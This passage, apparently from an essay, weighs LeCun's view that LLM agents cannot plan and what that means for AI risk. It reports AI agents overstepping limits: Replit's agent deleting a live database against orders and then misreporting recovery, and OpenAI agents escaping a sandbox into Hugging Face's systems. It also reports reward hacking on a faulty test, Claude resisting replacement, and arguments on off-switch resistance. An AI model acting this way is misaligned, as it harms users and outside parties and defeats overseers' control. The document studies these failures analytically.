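The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. This is useful because LLMs usually choose their tokens partly at random and a booking agent sees only a few web pages. For agents that act at random,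 the result requires a failure rate below one half and gives a looser bound, about 0.12 instead of 0.075 in the example above.

This supports LeCun's view that capable agents need a world model, but undermines his view that the model has to be a separate part. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how one network could both choose actions and predict their consequences. Text on the internet describes situations, actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to continue it can predict what someone will do next and what will happen afterwards. For example, a complaint by a traveller stranded without a hotel can help the network learn both how people act and what their actions lead to.

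The theorem doesn't establish that today's LLM agents have a good world model. It applies only to agents that meet its standard of competence, and GPT-5 consistently failed many of METR's tasks of around two hours. Even for a capable agent, the theorem shows only that an observer could recover a model from the agent's behaviour. The agent may not use that model to compare possible actions before choosing one.

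LeCun and Randall Balestriero made a newer claim in October, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. They said that a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger. Even if they are right, the Push-T results show that a more accurate representation does not automatically make an agent more reliable.

### Reasoning in words as a form of planning

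An LLM can also write its predictions down before it acts, in the chain of thought that LeCun dismisses as inefficient.

LeCun is surely right that a robot arm needs a separate world model. V-JEPA 2 scores 8,000 candidate movements in 16 seconds, or one every two milliseconds. An LLM would take far longer to describe one movement, and words are a poor way to specify a movement of a few centimetres.

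An LLM planning a trip to Paris can start with five sensible itineraries, whereas V-JEPA 2 needs thousands of candidate plans, partly because it starts from random ones. Developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length, and these models often try an approach, find a fault and go back. This search is slow, but a few minutes of it costs far less than a wasted airfare. The accuracy of the model's written predictions matters more than the speed of its search.

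An agent can also test an action first instead of predicting its result. A coding agent can run a change on a copy of the program, and a booking agent can put a fare on hold while it looks for a room. Richens and colleagues quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks's old argument that the world is its own best model. This is often true for software, because programs are easy to copy. It is less helpful for a robot holding a wine glass, because the robot can't easily practice on a copy.

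### Unfamiliar games and dirty dishes

In his Brown slides, LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, and asks why AI can't solve a new problem the first time by searching for a solution. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games without instructions, tests a similar ability. Players have to discover by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning.

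When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The November score makes it hard to maintain that LLM agents can't learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions, though LeCun could have cited the March result as strong support for that claim.

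LeCun could still reasonably reply that the games consist of grids of coloured cells, which are much closer to symbols than to video from a moving camera, and that mistakes in a game have minor consequences. The result is therefore strong evidence against his broad claim about LLM agents, but very little evidence against his narrow claim about physical data.

LeCun supports the narrow claim by pointing to everyday tasks that people learn easily and AI systems have not mastered. A ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without training, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. AI systems pass the bar exam, he says in the slides, "but where are my Level-5 self-driving car and my domestic robot?" A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can, which is well beyond what driverless taxis restricted to parts of certain cities can do.

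This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects success at text to carry over to the physical world, but it also applies to LeCun's approach. V-JEPA 2 grasped a box in only a quarter of its attempts. A more recent JEPA-based robot controller, described in *La-JEPA* (2026), succeeded 95.2% of the time on 20 simulated tasks in tidy scenes but 56.5% when the researchers randomized the scenes. A 17-year-old learner has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours, about a tenth of the hours of video that V-JEPA 2 needed before it was trained on robot data.

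## What the objection implies about the risks of AI agents

LeCun concludes that LLM agents are dangerous to deploy, because they act without foreseeing the results, but pose no threat to humanity's existence, because they cannot plan. These conclusions are compatible, since an agent can cause local harm without endangering humanity as a whole. Both assume that LLM agents lack foresight. If agents gain more of it, the accidents that worry LeCun should become rarer, but his reason for dismissing existential risk will weaken.

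### The debate with Adam Brown

LeCun gave the second argument in late 2025, in a public debate with Adam Brown, a physicist who works on AI at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder, he said that danger arises only if systems become autonomous, and that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. The following May, the description of an Unsupervised Learning podcast episode, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), still listed the inability to plan among his reasons for calling LLMs a dead end.

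Brown worried about what researchers call agentic misalignment, in which AI systems develop goals of their own and deceive people. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, an automatic summary of the debate, he cited tests at Anthropic in which its model Claude resisted being replaced and faked documents. Brown thought more powerful technology called for more concern, though according to the same summary he expected a renaissance rather than doomsday.

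LeCun and Brown were talking about different ways an agent can go wrong. LeCun's objection is about an agent that tries to do what its user wants but doesn't foresee that its next action will ruin the task. Brown was talking about an agent that achieves a goal its user never wanted.

### A deleted database and a faulty test

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of a project he was building with it, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

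This is close to an ideal case for LeCun. An agent with a good world model would have predicted an empty database and, if lost data counted against a plan, would have chosen another command. But an agent without that foresight would also have done no damage if it had obeyed Lemkin's instruction. Replit then moved to separate the databases that agents use for development from live ones, a remedy that didn't involve foresight.

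Experiments on cheating show the other kind of failure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

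Agents running on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing one in the record.

These agents could already predict well enough that the cheat would pass the tests and the honest answer would fail, so they cheated. A planner with a perfect world model and the goal of passing the tests would also find the cheat, probably faster. Better prediction would help only if the planner's objective also included something beyond the tests, such as whether the program works when a customer runs it. Somebody has to add that requirement, because making the world model more accurate doesn't change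 the objective.

The experiments are narrower than Brown's worry. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and breaking a rule to get work accepted is very different from having a secret goal. The results also varied a lot between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may explain part of this variation. If so, developers can improve an LLM agent's aims without giving it a separate planner, though LeCun's dismissal of fine-tuning as a route to safety might suggest otherwise.

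### The Hugging Face incident

During internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an interview for Fortune. He said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments for testing them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

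Recent incidents support the part about poor oversight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes those warning signs and adds that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. In the four cases that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the real internet. A model that believes it is attacking a simulated company has been badly misinformed, whatever its other faults, and a planner with a world model would have started from the same false description.

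However, OpenAI disagrees with LeCun about its own incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The company promised better sandboxes, as LeCun would want, but also stricter alignment requirements.

Even on LeCun's reading, the incident is not very reassuring. If the agents were doing what they had been asked, they pursued an assigned goal by means that nobody had asked for and that harmed an outside company, which is what people fear from badly specified goals. His diagnosis also fits poorly with his case for world models. If good sandboxes would have been enough to prevent the break-in, developers can prevent serious accidents with LLM agents without changing the architecture.

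It also weakens one of LeCun's older reassurances. In June 2023, he dismissed the idea of a superintelligent AI escaping human control, because people "are not stupid enough" to give vast power to systems they have not thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Fortune, 2023). Three years later, he described a leading laboratory's sandboxes as horribly designed. This doesn't refute him, since the agents of 2026 were not superintelligent and nobody had given them infinite power, but it does make the competence of AI developers a poor thing to rely on.

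### How much comfort there is in incapacity

The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for the claim that LLMs are safe because they cannot plan. If the agents planned the break-in, the claim is false, at least for software. If they broke in by some cruder process that LeCun would not call planning, then an inability to plan offers less protection than he supposed.

LeCun can reasonably reply that computer security is a matter of code, which he has always treated as an exception. Breaking into a company is also far less than wiping out humanity, which would presumably require long-term success in the physical world against human resistance. The incident is good evidence that LLM agents can do serious harm without permission, but weak evidence about whether they could cause human extinction.

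Other people are also reassured by the models' limits, but they treat those limits as temporary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of that report.

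In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

LeCun's version of this argument is much stronger than METR's. He thinks the limit comes from the architecture, so it should hold however much developers scale LLMs up. METR's judgement covers particular models in a particular month, and at their recent pace the time horizons it measures would have more than doubled between July and December. Anyone relying on that judgement therefore has to keep checking new models. If LeCun is right, those checks are unnecessary, but the record of LLM agents on long software tasks gives little reason to stop them.

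### Guardrails for a planner

LeCun relies on guardrail objectives to keep the more capable systems he hopes to build safe. In the Paris talk transcribed by Language Log, he asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasted them with LLMs, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes bad outputs less likely but still possible, and a cleverly worded request can sometimes bring them back. A planner with guardrails would have what LeCun calls safety "by construction", because it would check every plan against fixed rules before acting, whatever the user had typed.

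With these rules added, the planner's formula becomes

(a₁*, …, a_T*) = argmin over a₁, …, a_T of C(ŝ_T), subject to g_j(ŝ_t) ≤ 0 for every rule j and step t

where C is the cost of the final state, low when the task is done, and ŝ_t is the state that the world model predicts after t actions. Each g_j is one guardrail, written so that a positive value means a violation. For a kitchen robot holding a knife, g could be 50 centimetres minus the distance from the blade to the nearest person. The planner throws out any plan that brings the predicted distance below 50 centimetres, even if it would be the quickest way to slice the cucumber.

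LeCun often illustrates this with an example he attributes to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about machines with badly specified goals. Someone sends a robot to fetch coffee, and the robot kills a person who is standing in its way. On the Information Bottleneck podcast, LeCun said this would be easy to fix by giving the robot a guardrail against hurting people, so that it would ask the person to move.

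That is a good answer to the story as he tells it, but Russell's own point is different. Russell says "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead", so a robot built to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off. A rule against hurting people doesn't cover this, because disabling a switch hurts nobody. An engineer could add a rule about the switch, but the robot might still lock the kitchen door or talk its owner out of going near the switch. The engineer would have to write a rule for each of these tactics, or find a way to write a general rule against resisting control in a form a computer can evaluate.

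Some rules are easy to write, such as one that forbids a travel-booking agent to spend more than $2,000 without asking. That rule makes the agent safer, and a spending limit on a payment card would do the same for an LLM agent. "Never book anything the traveller will regret" would be much more useful, but nobody knows how to write it as a function.

### Predicted safety and real safety

The hats in the formula matter because they show that the rules apply to predicted states rather than the real ones in which harm happens. If the world model predicts that the blade will stay 50 centimetres away from a person but it comes within 10, the plan satisfies the guardrail and the person may still get cut.

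Engineers normally deal with this by leaving a margin. If the predicted distance is never wrong by more than ε, then requiring a predicted distance of at least 50 centimetres plus ε guarantees a real distance of at least 50 centimetres. But ε has to hold for every plan the planner might choose, including plans unlike anything in the training data, and learned world models don't come with such a bound. A new background colour ruined LeWorldModel's performance on Push-T, and there is no obvious reason why a guardrail that used the same model's predictions would have kept working.

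Searching through many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose a planner considers 8,000 candidates, about as many as V-JEPA 2 does, and 1,000 of them would injure someone. If the world model has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly passing each dangerous plan, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The planner won't necessarily pick that plan, but if the person is standing in the way, it may well have the best score, because the shortest route goes through the person.

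A sandbox or a restricted database login doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks the action itself without relying on a prediction. Such limits are blunt and can have gaps, as OpenAI discovered. A sensible designer would probably want both safeguards that rely on prediction and safeguards that don't, whether the agent is a planner or an LLM agent.

### Byrnes's critique

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the most detailed criticism of this part of LeCun's design. Steven Byrnes, who works full time on aligning AI systems of this general type, examined everything the 2022 paper says about its Intrinsic Cost module, the fixed component that scores how bad a state is. LeCun made the module untrainable so that the agent couldn't drift towards bad behaviour. LeCun's paper suggests including something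 like hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social drives such as pleasure at seeing people happy.

Byrnes argues that the first group would work against human control. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Leaving out hunger doesn't solve the problem, because a system that only wants to design a better solar cell also does better with more resources and nobody able to switch it off. LeCun usually replies to such fears that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. That reply doesn't address the argument, which assumes only that a system has a goal and can plan well enough to work out what would help achieve it.

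The social drives have a different weakness. The paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people label video frames for signs such as joy and praise, and a network trained on the labels becomes a fixed part of the cost function. A capable planner could then get an excellent score by keeping people drugged and grateful, or by making films with odd textures that happen to fool the network. The search is as good at finding this error in the objective as it is at finding the error in the world model in the knife problem.

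In the comments below the essay, a reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's representations, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce one of the problems but didn't see why it would remove it. He also asked how a fixed cost module could keep reading those representations correctly if the world model keeps learning, since learning changes them. Numbers that once indicated a frightened person could come to indicate something else. LeCun's later research has made this problem more pressing. Freezing the world model would avoid it, but AdaJEPA succeeded in unfamiliar mazes because its model kept adjusting.

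*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might deal with his objections. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people have brains with built-in drives and are often kind. But he objects that LeCun treats the problem as a detail. Byrnes would stop the rest of the research programme until someone had solved it.

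LeCun's argument gives some force to worries about machines that can plan, though such worries seem premature while these machines still struggle to pick up a box. He says LLMs are no existential threat because they can't plan, but his company aims to build machines that can. If it succeeds, his reassurance in the debate with Brown won't apply to its products, and their safety will depend on guardrails that so far exist mostly in presentations. Robot arms would be a good place to start testing those guardrails, while a failure is unlikely to do more damage than breaking a cup.
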